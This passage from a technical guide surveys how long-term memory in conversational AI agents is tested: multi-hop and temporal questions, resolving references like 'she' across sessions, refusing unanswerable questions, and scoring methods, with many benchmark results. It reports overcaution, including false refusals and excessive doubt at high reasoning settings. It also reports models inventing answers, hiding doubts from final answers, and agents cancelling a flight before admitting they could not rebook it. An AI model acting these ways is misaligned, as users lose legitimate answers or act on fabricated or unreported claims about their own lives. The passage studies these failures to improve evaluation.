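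The scores differ accordingly. RAW-RAG answered 92.3% of LoCoMo's multi-hop questions correctly with GPT-4.1-mini, while GPT-5-mini with the full history answered 28% correctly on MemoryAgentBench's longest list. The faulty answer key, which affects 34 of the list's 100 chain questions, explains part of that gap. But even if all 28 of the model's right answers were among the 66 unaffected questions, it would have scored only 42% on them, compared with 78% on questions that need one fact.

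### Which questions remain hardest

The table below gives accuracy on the short version of LongMemEval, which has 133 questions of each type. The figures for EverOS, another memory system, come from *Reglos* (2026). *TiMem* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that summarises the history by session, day and week. The readers and judges differ between rows, so only comparisons within a row are safe.

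| System | Reader | Several sessions | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos | Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.7% | 95.5% |
| Chronos | GPT-4o | 91.7% | 90.2% |
| Reglos | Qwen3.8-27B | 76.7% | 84.2% |
| EverOS | Qwen3.8-27B | 72.9% | 83.5% |
| RAW-RAG | GPT-4.1-mini | 77.7% | 81.5% |
| TiMem | GPT-4o-mini | 70.8% | 68.4% |

With the older GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, questions about time and questions that combine sessions are about equally hard. With the other readers, questions that combine sessions score four to eleven points lower, and for RAW-RAG and for Chronos with Opus they score lowest of all six types. The errors that Sen and colleagues examined suggest that this is because a better reader can subtract dates correctly but can't count records that were not retrieved. Moving from GPT-4o to Opus halved the mistakes in counting and arithmetic, but failure to retrieve the evidence remained the most common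 error with both models.

Collecting facts is even harder in much longer histories. *Context as an Environment* (2026) compares four systems on BEAM's 10-million-token conversations. Scores out of 100 ranged from 9.6 to 26.1 for combining sessions, 16.3 to 58.8 for temporal questions and 20.2 to 67.5 for ordering. Three of the systems did worst on combining sessions, but the fourth did better on that than on temporal or ordering questions. The paper's own system, Scroll, could reach the records it missed, but its overly narrow filters left some of them out of the count.

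The pattern is less clear on shorter BEAM conversations. *Eywa* (2026) reports 90.0% on temporal questions, 87.8% on combining sessions and 79.5% on ordering, with 70 questions of each type. In *Fortunate Recall* (2026), also with 70 temporal questions, the proposed system got 26 right (37%) and Mem0 got 15 (21%). The temporal scores in the two papers reflect differences in set-up as well as in memory, so testers looking for the weakest ability should compare question types within one run.

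## Testing whether the agent knows who or what is meant

The question "What instrument does my manager's daughter play?" names neither Priya nor Mei, so the agent has to work out who the daughter is before it can look for the answer. The agent faces the same problem when it reads histories, because people rarely repeat a full name once they have given it. Linguists use the term "reference resolution" for deciding which person, thing or event an expression stands for.

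| Kind of reference | Example | What the agent must work out |
|---|---|---|
| Pronoun | "I saw her again" | Which woman the user means |
| Description | "the dentist my sister recommended" | Whom the sister recommended |
| Order | "the first box I bought" | Which boxes the user bought, and when |
| Shared name | "Alex", from a user who knows two | Which Alex |
| Changing description | "this blue pot", later "the one on the balcony" | That both phrases mean the same plant |

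The plant example comes from *MemRR* (Lei, Wang and colleagues, 2026), where the user also calls the plant "the one I just bought" and "the one I pruned". A system can store all four remarks and still treat them as referring to four different plants. *CUE-Mem* (2026) calls this a cross-session association failure.

*IRC-Bench* (2026) uses real reminiscences in which speakers allude to well-known people, places and events without ever naming them. Identifying these takes general knowledge, so a failure is weak evidence about the agent's memory store.

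### Three ways to store one sentence

On 20 June, the user in the Leeds and Bristol history says, "I saw her again and she filled the tooth today." A memory system that extracts facts might store any of these records:

| Record | Does a keyword search for "Okoye" find it? | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|
| She filled the tooth. | No | Yes, but "she" could be anyone |
| Ana filled the tooth. | No | No |
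| Dr Okoye filled the user's tooth on 20 June 2026. | Yes | Yes |

The question "Who filled my tooth?" would probably retrieve the vague record, but the reader could not tell who "she" was. The record also omits the word "again", which showed that the user had seen this woman before. The false record does more harm, because it looks like a complete answer and gives the reader no reason to search further. If the system has discarded the original message, nothing can correct the mistake.

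To write the correct record, the system needs the session of 10 April, ten weeks earlier. The 2025 version of Mem0 would have had the dentist's name during fact extraction only if its running summary had kept the name.

Plain retrieval cannot store the false record, but it does keep the vague wording, so a keyword search for "Okoye" misses the June session.

### Resolving references before or after the question

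A system can replace "she" with a name when it writes the record, or it can keep the original words and interpret them when a question arrives. If it resolves the reference early, it does the work once, with the surrounding messages available, and the record is easier to find by name. Waiting lets the agent use anything the user said later, and a mistake affects one answer instead of putting an error in the stored record. But waiting works only if the search finds the passage that identifies "she".

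An experiment on a related problem suggests that a wrong link can do more harm than a missing one. Deng and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Stale, Misattributed, or Late*, filed each fact under a key for a person and an attribute, such as the time of Alex's daily meeting. A new value under the same key replaced the old one. Simple rules assigned the right key to 80.7% of the messages, while four small language models did so for 98.0% to 99.6%. Yet the rules gave the reader better input. With the rules, 78.1% of prompts contained the current value and neither an old value nor a fact about someone else, compared with 56.0% to 64.4% with the models.

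The rules assigned no key to 245 messages but never assigned a wrong one. The models left only 5 to 25 messages without a key but filed 13 to 93 under the wrong attribute of the right person. A missing key leaves the old value beside the new one, whereas a wrong key can retire an unrelated fact that is still true. Confusing two people would presumably do similar damage.

The rules relied on a fixed list of attributes, which real conversations lack. Without such a list, no method gave both relevant messages the same key for more than two of 32 LongMemEval questions about updated facts.

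Ahuja, Tanov and colleagues (2026), in *DISCERN*, argue that a system should wait until a question arrives to decide which entity a name refers to. Their system does this by linking similar names in the store but never merging them. They tested it on ENT-310, a set of 310 questions about invented companies, including pairs such as Zephyron Cloud Solutions and Zephyron Cloud Systems. On 15 of the questions, the right response is to ask which company the user means. The system did so on 12 of them, and none of the eight comparison systems did so on more than 6.

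Fifteen questions are very few, and the system's result on them ranged from 8 to 14 across separate runs that differed only in how many tools it could use per turn. Another 71 questions clearly name one company and test whether the agent keeps facts about a similarly named one out of its answer. The system scored 81.7% on these, below the 90.1% of an agent that only searched the raw text several times. Its advantage was therefore in asking for clarification, not in keeping facts about the two companies separate.

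### People who share a name

A search can return facts about the wrong person even when the store keeps people with similar names separate. Deng and Sinchaisri tested this with 1,200 half-written messages, such as "the standup with Alex is at", for which the memory had to supply the missing fact. In 223 of them, the name could refer to more than one person. The search returned up to six facts for each message, and in 145 of the 223 cases (65%) these included the same kind of fact about a different person with that name. The right fact still ranked first in 94 of the 145, so a tester who checked only the top result would have missed the problem in most of these cases.

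One remedy kept only facts about the person the user was writing to. It removed all mix-ups but recalled 2% of the facts needed about anybody else. A softer rule favoured facts about that person, people connected with them and people mentioned recently. It reduced mix-ups from 12.1% to 3.2% of all requests and recalled 98.5% of the facts needed about other people.

The softer rule needs a separate entry for each person. When the researchers put all ten LoCoMo conversations into one store, several speakers shared a first name, so two different men could both appear as "john". For questions about such speakers, 54.3% of prompts contained a fact from a namesake's conversation. This problem does not arise when each conversation has its own store. The percentages measure what reached the reader, which may still have answered correctly.

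### References to things in photographs

MemRR is the largest test devoted to references, with 2,271 questions about ten imagined users. Each user's history has about 20 sessions, 111 photographs and 1.1 million tokens, of which about 210,000 are text. A user might show a photograph of a shop and later call it "the store with the green sign", even though nobody has described the sign in words. A language model generated the conversations. People wrote most of the questions and answers and checked them in three rounds.

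Two judge models marked each answer on a five-step scale from 0 to 1. The table gives average scores for five of the seven question types, but the overall column covers all seven. The last three systems used Gemini 2.5 Flash as the reader.

| System | Objects | Events | Settings | Relations | Identity over time | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3, full history | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.59 |
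| Gemini 3.1 Pro, full history | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, full history | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.25 | 0.39 |
| RAG-Anything | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.27 |
| SimpleMem | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| Plain retrieval | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.21 |

With the same reader, every memory system did worse than giving the reader the full history. SimpleMem, which compresses conversations into short records, did no better overall than plain retrieval. Both received captions instead of the photographs.

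Lei and colleagues use the label "reference resolution" for questions about objects, events and settings. Only 84 of those 763 questions need evidence from more than one session, so they mostly test whether a model can connect a phrase with something nearby. The "identity over time" questions test long-term memory better, since 692 of the 694 need evidence from several sessions. They are also the hardest for every system in the table. But many also ask for a count, a sequence or a total. In one example, the agent has to add up the prices of several earlier purchases, so a wrong total could mean that it misidentified an item or that it forgot a price.

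Much of the difficulty also comes from the pictures. When two leading models received only the sessions containing the evidence, they earned at least partial credit on 86.9% of the questions. Replacing the photographs with captions lowered this to 56.7%, and removing the captions too lowered it to 38.8%. A text-only system may therefore score low because the captions left out a necessary detail, such as the green sign.

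### Names replaced by pronouns in later sessions

Testers who work only with text can adapt existing dialogues, as Chatterjee and Agarwal (2025) did with two datasets in *Semantic Anchoring in Agentic Memory*. For MultiWOZ-Long, they split conversations about hotels, restaurants and taxis into sessions so that a question in one session depends on a detail from an earlier one. Some later mentions are pronouns or paraphrases, as in "Did he confirm the time for the taxi?" For DialogRE-L, which tests relations between people and things, they replaced repeated names in later sessions with pronouns or descriptions where possible.

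The paper's own system runs each message through a program that links pronouns and descriptions to the people or things they stand for. The system also analyses the grammar of each sentence and labels how messages relate, for example as a contrast or a cause. The table shows the share of factual questions answered correctly.

| System | MultiWOZ-Long | DialogRE-L |
|---|---|---|
| Current message only | 54.1% | 49.8% |
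| Embedding search | 71.6% | 68.7% |
| Search by shared names | 75.9% | 72.1% |
| Semantic Anchoring | 83.5% | 81.4% |

Removing the reference-linking program lowered the MultiWOZ-Long score from 83.5% to 80.1%. Removing the labels for how messages relate instead lowered it to 78.8%. Linking mistakes accounted for 27% of the remaining failures. In one, the program merged two people named Alex, a guest and an agent, so the search returned the guest's preferences when the user meant the agent.

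These scores are weak evidence of how well agents resolve references. GPT-3.5 got about half of the questions right without any history, so many of them do not test memory. The paper does not report how many questions there were, and GPT-3.5 is several generations old.

*MOMENTO* (Merin, Anugraha and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on tasks such as making reservations and placing orders. The 161 tasks span several sessions and include implicit references to earlier sessions, changed preferences and contradictory updates. Gemma 4 31B, the most consistent of five models, completed 78.3% of the tasks at least once in three attempts but only 47.8% in all three. Most failures came from skipped checks, such as not looking up the user's current membership benefits. This is closer to relying on an outdated fact than to misunderstanding a reference. The test has no separate score for references.

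### Linking mentions across sessions

*ContextFact* (Huang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines early and late resolution. A language model extracts facts from each session and lists the people, objects and events they concern. It replaces pronouns whose meaning is clear and otherwise keeps the original words. The model then decides whether each new entry matches similar ones from earlier sessions. After the last session, it rereads the original messages and merges or separates entries where the first decision was wrong. The system produces a summary and a set of dated records for each person or thing, with links to the supporting facts.

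In the tooth example, the system might at first keep the June entry for "her" separate or merge it with Ana's. Rereading the April and June messages together gives the system a second chance to link the entry to Dr Okoye.

With Qwen3.5-27B as the reader, adding these entries to the extracted facts raised accuracy on LongMemEval from 87.6% to 91.0%. On LoCoMo's 282 questions that need several passages, accuracy rose from 77.0% to 84.0%, or 20 more right answers. Part of that gain came from giving the reader more text. When Huang and colleagues replaced the entries with twenty additional facts, accuracy was 81.2%, so the entries themselves accounted for about eight of the 20 additional right answers.

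The final rereading helped less consistently. With Qwen, it raised accuracy on the same questions from 81.2% to 84.0%, but with GPT-4.1-mini the score was 81.6% with or without it. Neither result measures how many references the system resolved correctly, because LoCoMo does not mark which questions depend on resolving a reference.

### Asking with a name and with a description

Neither LoCoMo nor LongMemEval has a category for references. According to the lists in *Agent Zero Memory*, LongMemEval has categories for questions about the user's statements, the assistant's statements, preferences, several sessions, time and updates, and also tests declining to answer. Both benchmarks therefore count a failure to identify who "her" is as some other kind of error. In LongMemEval, "Who filled my tooth?" would be a question about several sessions. *MemBench* (2025) classifies a similar case as "multi-hop".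 A user gives their sister's name in one message and her birthday in another, and the question asks for the birthday of "someone named Amelia Brooks".

A tester can isolate the problem by asking for the same fact twice, once with the name and once with a description. Suppose the Leeds and Bristol history has another session, in which the user mentions that Dr Okoye's practice closes at noon on Fridays. The pair would be:

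- When does Dr Okoye's practice close on Fridays?
- When does the practice of the dentist my sister recommended close on Fridays?

The answer to both questions is noon, but only the description requires the agent to connect the new session with the one in April. The history should also include a second dentist with different hours, so that the agent can't succeed by picking the only dentist mentioned. The description must fit exactly one person. If it fits two, the agent should ask which one the user means, and if it fits nobody, the question is unanswerable.

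The agent should answer each question in a fresh conversation, so that the first does not give away the second. With 100 such pairs, the results might look like this:

| | Right with the description | Wrong with the description |
|---|---|---|
| Right with the name | 56 | 24 |
| Wrong with the name | 4 | 16 |

This imaginary agent scores 80% with names and 60% with descriptions. Of the 80 facts it could find by name, it missed 24 (30%) when the question used a description. The 16 pairs it got wrong both ways don't help measure how well it resolves references, because the agent may never have stored those facts. To check that the gap is not due to chance, the tester compares the 24 pairs it got right only with the name to the 4 it got right only with the description. If the wording made no difference, those 28 pairs would split roughly evenly.

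The form of the question also affects the search. *Does Memory Need Graphs?* (2026) describes a case in which a user asked what they had mentioned cooking for a friend a couple of days earlier. A search that compared the question with the names of stored items returned general entries such as "recipe ideas" and missed the answer, chocolate cake. Repeating the pairs with only the gold evidence shows whether the gap comes from the search or the reader.

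The tester can apply the same method to the history by preparing two copies that differ in one message, with "Dr Okoye filled the tooth" in one and "she filled the tooth" in the other, and asking the agent the same question with each. If the agent uses a memory system, the tester should also read the record that system wrote, since the agent can answer correctly from the original message even when the stored record is wrong, such as "Ana filled the tooth".

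## Testing whether the agent refuses questions its history cannot answer

Some questions have no answer in the history, even when the agent correctly works out who or what the user means. The user in the Leeds and Bristol history has mentioned a sister but never a brother. If the user asks "What is my brother's name?", the agent should reply that the history does not contain the name, because any name it gave would be invented.

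Such an error is hard for users to catch. *REMORA* (Jawaid, Uddin and colleagues, 2026) describes a voice assistant for people with memory loss. It points out that users can check a claim about the world against other sources, but not a claim about a conversation in their own kitchen. Someone who asks the assistant has often forgotten the answer and may act on whatever it replies.

### Why search invites invention

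For the question about the brother, a top-k search still returns k records, and the one about Ana probably ranks first. The reader model then receives a plausible name along with a prompt to supply one.

Discarding weak matches helps only partly, because a match score measures how similar two texts are, not whether one answers the other. To say when the user last saw Dr Okoye, the agent needs the message "I saw her again and she filled the tooth today". That message may match its question less closely than the message about Ana matches the question about the brother. A cut-off high enough to discard the message about Ana could then also discard evidence the agent needs.

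### Facts never given and facts lost

"I don't know" is the correct reply only when the user's history does not contain the answer. For example, a user might ask for their brother's name. If they never mentioned a brother, the reply is correct. If they named him in May, but the memory system dropped the message or the search missed it, the same reply is a false refusal. The model that writes the answer cannot tell these cases apart, because in both it receives records without the name.

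*Auditing Long-Term Memory Evaluation* (Chanhnourack, 2026) traces a LongMemEval question that went wrong in this way. The question asks how many different doctors the user visited, and the correct answer is three. A simple search passed ten sessions to the reader but missed all three that mention the doctors, so the reader answered that the history recorded no visits. That answer was reasonable given the ten sessions, but it was a false refusal by the agent as a whole. A wider search found the missing sessions, and the reader then answered correctly.

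A reader that lacks the evidence may also guess, and some guesses will match the answer key. Xue, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers from Insufficient Histories*, measured how often this happens, using short generated logs of operations on imaginary devices. They cut each log to 768 tokens and asked the reader about a device's state at a given time. The remaining text is sufficient for a question if the answer is the same in every complete log that follows the stated rules and would leave exactly that text after the cut. To prove that a text is insufficient, the researchers constructed a second valid log that leaves the same text but has a different answer.

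Suppose the visible part of a log shows a device switching to channel A at time 10, and the question asks for its channel at time 20. The log may end after that entry, which makes the answer A, or it may continue with a switch to channel B at time 20. The reader cannot know which, so it should decline. The reader can still say that the device's first channel was A, because the log is in chronological order and nothing is missing from the beginning.

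The prompt explained these rules and told the reader to reply "UNDETERMINED" when the text did not settle the answer.

| Reader's reply | Qwen3-32B | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| **Text insufficient (203 questions)** | | |
| Declined | 7 | 21 |
| Gave an answer that matched the key | 87 | 85 |
| Gave an answer that did not match | 109 | 97 |
| **Text sufficient (104 questions)** | | |
| Gave the right answer | 83 | 77 |
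| Declined | 4 | 23 |
| Gave another reply | 17 | 4 |

DeepSeek declined 22% of the questions it had enough evidence to answer, but only 10% of those it didn't. Qwen declined between 3% and 4% of each kind. A refusal from either model was therefore not a sign that evidence was missing. Scoring against the answer key alone would also have marked each model correct on more than 40% of the questions that lacked sufficient evidence.

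Guessing correctly is easier here than in a conversation, because there are only a few channels to choose from, while a user's brother could have any of many names. Xue and colleagues switched reasoning off and limited replies to 64 tokens, so the results do not show the best these models can do. But a simple program that applied the stated rules handled every classified case correctly, so the task was not hard.

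### How testers make unanswerable questions

One method is to alter an answerable question, as Wu and colleagues did for LongMemEval's 30 false-premise questions. In the Leeds and Bristol history, "Who filled my tooth?" might become "When did Ana fill my tooth?" Chanhnourack reports that 12 of the 30 came from questions that combine several sessions, and six each came from questions about time, updated facts and single statements by the user. The data files still list 58 evidence sessions for these questions, about two each, so the history contains closely related material that could mislead a model reading it.

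A question can also be unanswerable without assuming anything false. For example, the user has a dentist, but her first name is not in the history, so the agent only has to say that the information is missing. A good reply to the question about Ana also corrects the false assumption. The question about the commute after the move is a third case, because the history contains an old answer that is now uncertain.

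LoCoMo's adversarial questions also have false premises, but many papers, including *Agent Zero Memory*, leave them out. *MemOps* (2026), a test of how systems carry out memory operations, reports that in LoCoMo's own analysis, models fell well short of people, particularly on adversarial questions and questions about time. Leaving out the adversarial questions therefore removes one of the harder parts of the test.

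*MemFail* (Garg, Song and colleagues, 2026) tests refusal with questions about people who are absent from the agent's memory store. It uses 100 short generated essays, each giving four or five unusual details about one named person. One describes Yuki Tanaka, who maps shipwrecks and avoids shellfish because it gives her hives. Each essay comes with three questions, each equally likely to be direct or misleading. A direct question asks what food to avoid serving Yuki Tanaka. A misleading one asks whether Noah Brooks eats shellfish, and the agent should reply that it has no information about him. Of the 300 questions, 52.3% are misleading.

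All four memory systems in the study did well on the misleading questions. Errors were more likely when the search returned more records, because those records covered more people. The reader model sometimes replied that it did not remember the person in the question, but then answered using someone else's habits. A tester has to mark such a reply wrong even though it begins like a refusal.

The direct questions are a necessary control, because a system with an empty store would get every misleading question right. Most of the systems lost details by compressing the long essays too much, while Mem0 failed to store some details.

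Anyone who reuses the task should also check the names, because the 100 essays and the misleading questions draw on the same pool of 30. If all the essays go into one store, Noah Brooks may have an essay of his own, and the answer "I have no information about him" would then be false.

Another method is to remove the evidence and leave the question unchanged. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) did this with mathematics and science problems by deleting the background information preceding the question. A memory tester could do the same by deleting a session. Without the session of 10 April, the Leeds and Bristol history no longer shows who filled the tooth. The tester then has to check that no other session contains the answer.

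The share of unanswerable questions varies greatly between tests:

| Test | Unanswerable questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| LongMemEval | 30 of 500 | 6% |
| BEAM | 200 of 2,000 | 10% |
| LoCoMo with the adversarial questions | 446 of 1,986 | 22% |
| *MemFail*, absent-person task | 157 of 300 | 52% |

An agent that declined every question would score 6% on LongMemEval and 52% on the *MemFail* task.

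### Counting correct and false refusals

A tester needs at least three figures:

- **Accuracy on answerable questions:** right answers divided by the number of answerable questions.
- **Correct refusal rate:** refusals of unanswerable questions divided by the number of unanswerable questions.
- **False refusal rate:** refusals of answerable questions divided by the number of answerable questions.

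Overall accuracy can hide large differences between agents. Here are two imaginary results on LongMemEval:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers to 470 answerable questions | 376 (80.0%) | 349 (74.3%) |
| Correct refusals of 30 unanswerable questions | 0 (0%) | 27 (90%) |
| Overall | 376 of 500 (75.2%) | 376 of 500 (75.2%) |

Agent A never refuses questions that its history cannot answer, while Agent B usually does. Agent B also gets 27 fewer answerable questions right than Agent A. The false refusal rate helps to show whether this is because B is too cautious and refuses answerable questions, or because it answers them wrongly.

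If u is the share of unanswerable questions, A the accuracy on answerable ones and R the correct refusal rate, then

overall accuracy = (1 − u)A + uR.

Unanswerable questions make up 6% of LongMemEval (u = 0.06). A change that makes the agent more cautious therefore raises the overall score only if the correct refusal rate rises by more than 0.94/0.06, or about 16 points, for every point of accuracy lost on answerable questions. On BEAM, the refusal rate must rise by more than 9 points. Developers who tune a system to raise its LongMemEval total therefore have little reason to make it decline to answer.

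With only 30 questions, the refusal score is also imprecise. A result of 27 out of 30 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 74% to 97%. Some papers omit the score. Bao and colleagues note that some published LongMemEval results cover only the answerable questions, so an agent that always invents an answer is not penalized for it. Other papers, such as the one on Chronos, count the 30 questions in their original categories, such as time and updates, so readers cannot see the refusal score separately.

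### Scoring questions in pairs

Paired questions prevent an agent from scoring well by always answering or always declining. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 263 pairs of tasks for agents that use tools, for example to book travel or manage files. The two tasks in each pair differ in a single detail of the request, the tools or the data, and the agent should carry out one and abstain from the other. The agent gets credit only if it handles both correctly.

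Each test has two halves, and an agent scores only if it acts in one and declines in the other. An agent that always acts or always declines therefore scores 0%, and one that acts at random with probability p succeeds with probability p(1 − p), which is at most 25%. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%, and 13 scored below 50%. Some agents cancelled a flight before reporting that they could not rebook it. Their final messages alone would look like proper refusals, so the researchers also checked which actions each agent had taken.

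These tasks do not test memory of past conversations, but their scoring method could easily be adapted to do so. A tester could prepare two copies of a history, one with the session of 10 April and one without, and ask "Who filled my tooth?" after each. The agent would pass if it named Dr Okoye with the first copy and declined to answer with the second. An agent that had never stored the dentist's name would fail, because it would decline both times.

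### Which replies count as refusals

A judge model decides whether a reply is a refusal. LongMemEval's marking prompt, which Goel and colleagues reprint, gives the judge the question, an explanation of why the question can't be answered, and the reply. The agent can refuse by saying that the information is incomplete, or that the history contains related information but not what the question asks for. "You haven't mentioned a brother, but you have a sister called Ana" should therefore pass.

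Judges using this prompt can disagree about replies that correct the false premise and then answer a different question. For example, an agent asked when Ana filled the tooth might reply that Dr Okoye filled it on 20 June. Chanhnourack found three replies of this kind that GPT-4o accepted and another judge, GLM-5.3, rejected.

Such disagreements can change a ranking. When GPT-4o marked the answers, Claude Opus got 27 of the 30 unanswerable questions right and GPT-6.1 Sol got 26. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 marked the same answers, Opus fell to 20 while Sol stayed at 26. Overall, Opus led 479 to 474 under GPT-4o but trailed 469 to 471 under Sonnet. Opus led by four under both judges on the 470 answerable questions, so the reversal came entirely from the other 30. A tester should read all 30 replies, which takes a few minutes, and state which kinds of reply count as a refusal.

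### How often current models decline

Chanhnourack also gave several models the same retrieved sessions and notes for LongMemEval. GPT-4o marked the answers.

| Reader | Answerable (of 470) | Unanswerable (of 30) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus, first run | 452 | 27 | 479 |
| Claude Opus, second run | 450 | 25 | 475 |
| Grok 4.6, first run | 450 | 26 | 476 |
| Grok 4.6, second run | 447 | 27 | 474 |
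| GPT-6.1 Sol | 448 | 26 | 474 |
| GLM-5.3 | 445 | 26 | 471 |
| Kimi K3 | 444 | 21 | 465 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 407 | 29 | 436 |

The totals for Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 differ by six questions, five of them unanswerable. DeepSeek V4 Pro declined the most unanswerable questions but answered the fewest of the others correctly. This is consistent with a trade-off between accuracy and caution, but the results do not show how many of its 63 errors were false refusals. The differences in refusal scores are also uncertain. Kimi's 21 out of 30 has a 95% interval of about 52% to 83%, which overlaps with the interval for 27 out of 30. The models' tools and other instructions also differed, and the author developed the search on the same 500 questions.

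Better search gave GPT-6.1 Sol, the reader model, up to sixteen sessions instead of ten, plus notes that a program had compiled from them. Its score on answerable questions rose from 428 to 448, but its number of correct refusals stayed at 26. Extra text therefore does not always lead to more invented answers, although it sometimes did in *MemFail*.

Refusal scores on BEAM's million-token conversations vary more. *MemStrata* scored 57.5 out of 100 on 30 questions, compared with 53.3 for embedding search with the same reader, a difference of little more than one question. *Wontopos Tablet 2* reports 83.4 for its own system. The two papers used different judges and question samples, so the higher score is weak evidence that its system declines more reliably.

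A highly accurate agent may still answer when it should decline. Spencer sorted the errors of several memory systems into refusals and specific wrong answers. Specific wrong answers, which give the user no warning, made up 93.9% of the most accurate system's errors and 62.7% of the least accurate system's. The most accurate system still gave the fewest specific wrong answers in total, because it made fewer errors.

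### Telling the agent to decline

The simplest remedy is to instruct the agent to decline when the evidence is missing. *What Makes Agent Memory Useful for Reliable Unanswerable Question Handling?* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared such an instruction with memory that an agent had built up from experience. This memory holds lessons about how to act, not facts about a user. One lesson is that when a direct search is inconclusive, the agent should check whether a speculative idea is a recognised phenomenon.

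The agents answered general questions by searching Wikipedia for up to ten rounds. Each of four memory methods extracted lessons from 200 practice questions and supplied at most two lessons with each new question. The fixed instruction told the agent to decline if it could not give a valid answer, to ask for missing details and to point out false assumptions.

Each test set had 400 questions, half of them unanswerable. KUQ contains questions written by people, and UAQFact contains questions built from a database of facts. "Acceptable" is the share of unanswerable questions to which the agent responded by declining or asking for clarification, and "accuracy" is the share of answerable questions it got right. These are averages over three runs with DeepSeek-V3.2:

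| What the agent received | KUQ acceptable | KUQ accuracy | UAQFact acceptable | UAQFact accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction or memory | 19.5% | 51.0% | 65.3% | 64.3% |
| Fixed instruction | 60.7% | 44.7% | 87.0% | 51.2% |
| Expel | 33.0% | 51.5% | 73.7% | 60.7% |
| MemEvolve | 38.8% | 51.8% | 71.8% | 62.5% |
| AWM | 35.8% | 49.3% | 75.0% | 62.7% |
| AgentKB | 24.3% | 49.2% | 77.0% | 56.5% |
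| Fixed instruction and Expel | 87.5% | 38.0% | 94.8% | 46.2% |

The instruction tripled the share of acceptable responses on KUQ but lowered accuracy by 6.3 points. Learned memory also increased acceptable responses and lowered accuracy, but by smaller amounts. Combining the two made the agent decline to answer far more often and lowered accuracy further.

Whether the instruction is worth using depends on how much each kind of error matters. Tan and colleagues combine the two figures into one score, weighting accuracy at 0.7 and acceptable responses at 0.3. The instruction raised that score from 41.6 to 49.5 on KUQ but lowered it from 64.6 to 61.9 on UAQFact. It would have raised the score on both with equal weights, and lowered it on both with LongMemEval's proportions of 0.94 and 0.06.

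The benefits of learned memory were also inconsistent. Averaged over the four methods and both test sets, memory raised acceptable responses by 11.3 points with DeepSeek-V3.2 but only 2.9 with Qwen3-235B, and accuracy fell slightly with both. In a single run with GPT-5.5, three of the methods raised acceptable responses by an average of 2.8 points and accuracy by 3.0. Lessons from one test set often made the agent more cautious on another without reliably improving the combined score.

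The form of the lessons also affected the results. When the researchers stored successful attempts as general step-by-step procedures, DeepSeek reached 60.8% acceptable responses on KUQ with 50.2% accuracy. This matched the fixed instruction and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. Qwen reached only 30.8% acceptable responses with the same approach.

This experiment is only indirect evidence about memory of a user's history, because an agent that searches Wikipedia has to judge whether an answer exists anywhere, while an agent with a personal history only has to judge whether the user gave it. The researchers also tried two general memory systems, Mem0 and MemOS, and found no meaningful improvement.

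The results do not include a false refusal rate either, so the lower accuracy may reflect false refusals, wrong answers or both. Strongly encouraging caution can cause false refusals, as it did when Poikarayil and colleagues encouraged a small model to reply "UNKNOWN". A tester who adds such an instruction should therefore rerun the answerable questions and count the refusals.

### Reasoning models

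More reasoning does not necessarily help a model notice missing information. *AbstentionBench* combines 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, including questions with false premises, missing details or no known answer. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two models trained for reasoning with the models they were built from, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 32B. The reasoning versions were on average 24% worse at declining to answer, even on mathematics and science, which their training had emphasised.

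When a problem was missing a number, the models often assumed a value and solved the problem as if the user had supplied it. They sometimes expressed doubt in their written reasoning but left it out of the final answer. Raising the reasoning limit of one model, s1.1, from 512 to 4,096 tokens improved its accuracy on answerable questions, but its ability to decline unanswerable ones stayed the same or got worse. Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed.

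A possible cause is that this kind of training uses only answerable problems and rewards correct answers, so the model gets no practice in declining. Instructions describing when to decline helped both kinds of model, with little increase in false refusals.

All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and none of the questions involved a long personal history. In Chanhnourack's tests on LongMemEval, more reasoning seemed to cause the opposite problem, excessive doubt. Grok 4.6 scored 461 in its first run at the maximum reasoning setting, compared with 476 at the high setting. Of the 20 questions it lost, 16 were due to the model and not the judge. In 15 of those 16, the model was too doubtful, for example refusing an answerable question or leaving valid items out of a count. Its score on the unanswerable questions barely changed, at 27 instead of 26. The two settings also used different tools,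 so extra reasoning may not be the cause. The total score alone would not have shown that the model had started to doubt good evidence.

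## Scoring the answers and reading published scores

Testers mainly score answers in three ways. Word overlap measures how many words the reply shares with the answer key. A judge model takes the question, the key and the reply, and labels the reply right or wrong. A closed set, as in StateMemBench, lists the possible answers in advance, and a reply is right only if it matches the correct one. Changing the judge model reversed the order of Claude Opus and GPT-6.1 Sol on LongMemEval, although their answers stayed the same. Changing the scoring method can alter scores even more.

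### One reply under three methods

Suppose the user in the Leeds and Bristol history asks, "Which city do I live in?" The correct answer is "Bristol", and the agent replies, "You told me Leeds in March and Bristol in June."

| Method | Mark | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | 0.18 out of 1 | Only one of the reply's ten words is in the key |
| Judge with LongMemEval's rule for updated facts | Probably right | The reply contains the current city, and the rule allows earlier information beside it |
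| Closed set (Bristol or Leeds) | Wrong | The reply doesn't choose between the two |

The usual measure of word overlap is F1 = 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of the reply's words that are in the key and R is the share of the key's words that are in the reply. Here P is 1/10 and R is 1.

F1 is lower when a right answer is longer than the key. In an example from *Synthius-Mem* (2026), the key to a question about a speaker's pets is "Two cats and a dog". The agent's 13-word reply correctly included all five of those words and added the pets' names, but a simple word count gives it an F1 of only 0.56. A wrong answer can score higher. If the key were "The user lives in Bristol", the reply "The user lives in Leeds" would score 0.8.

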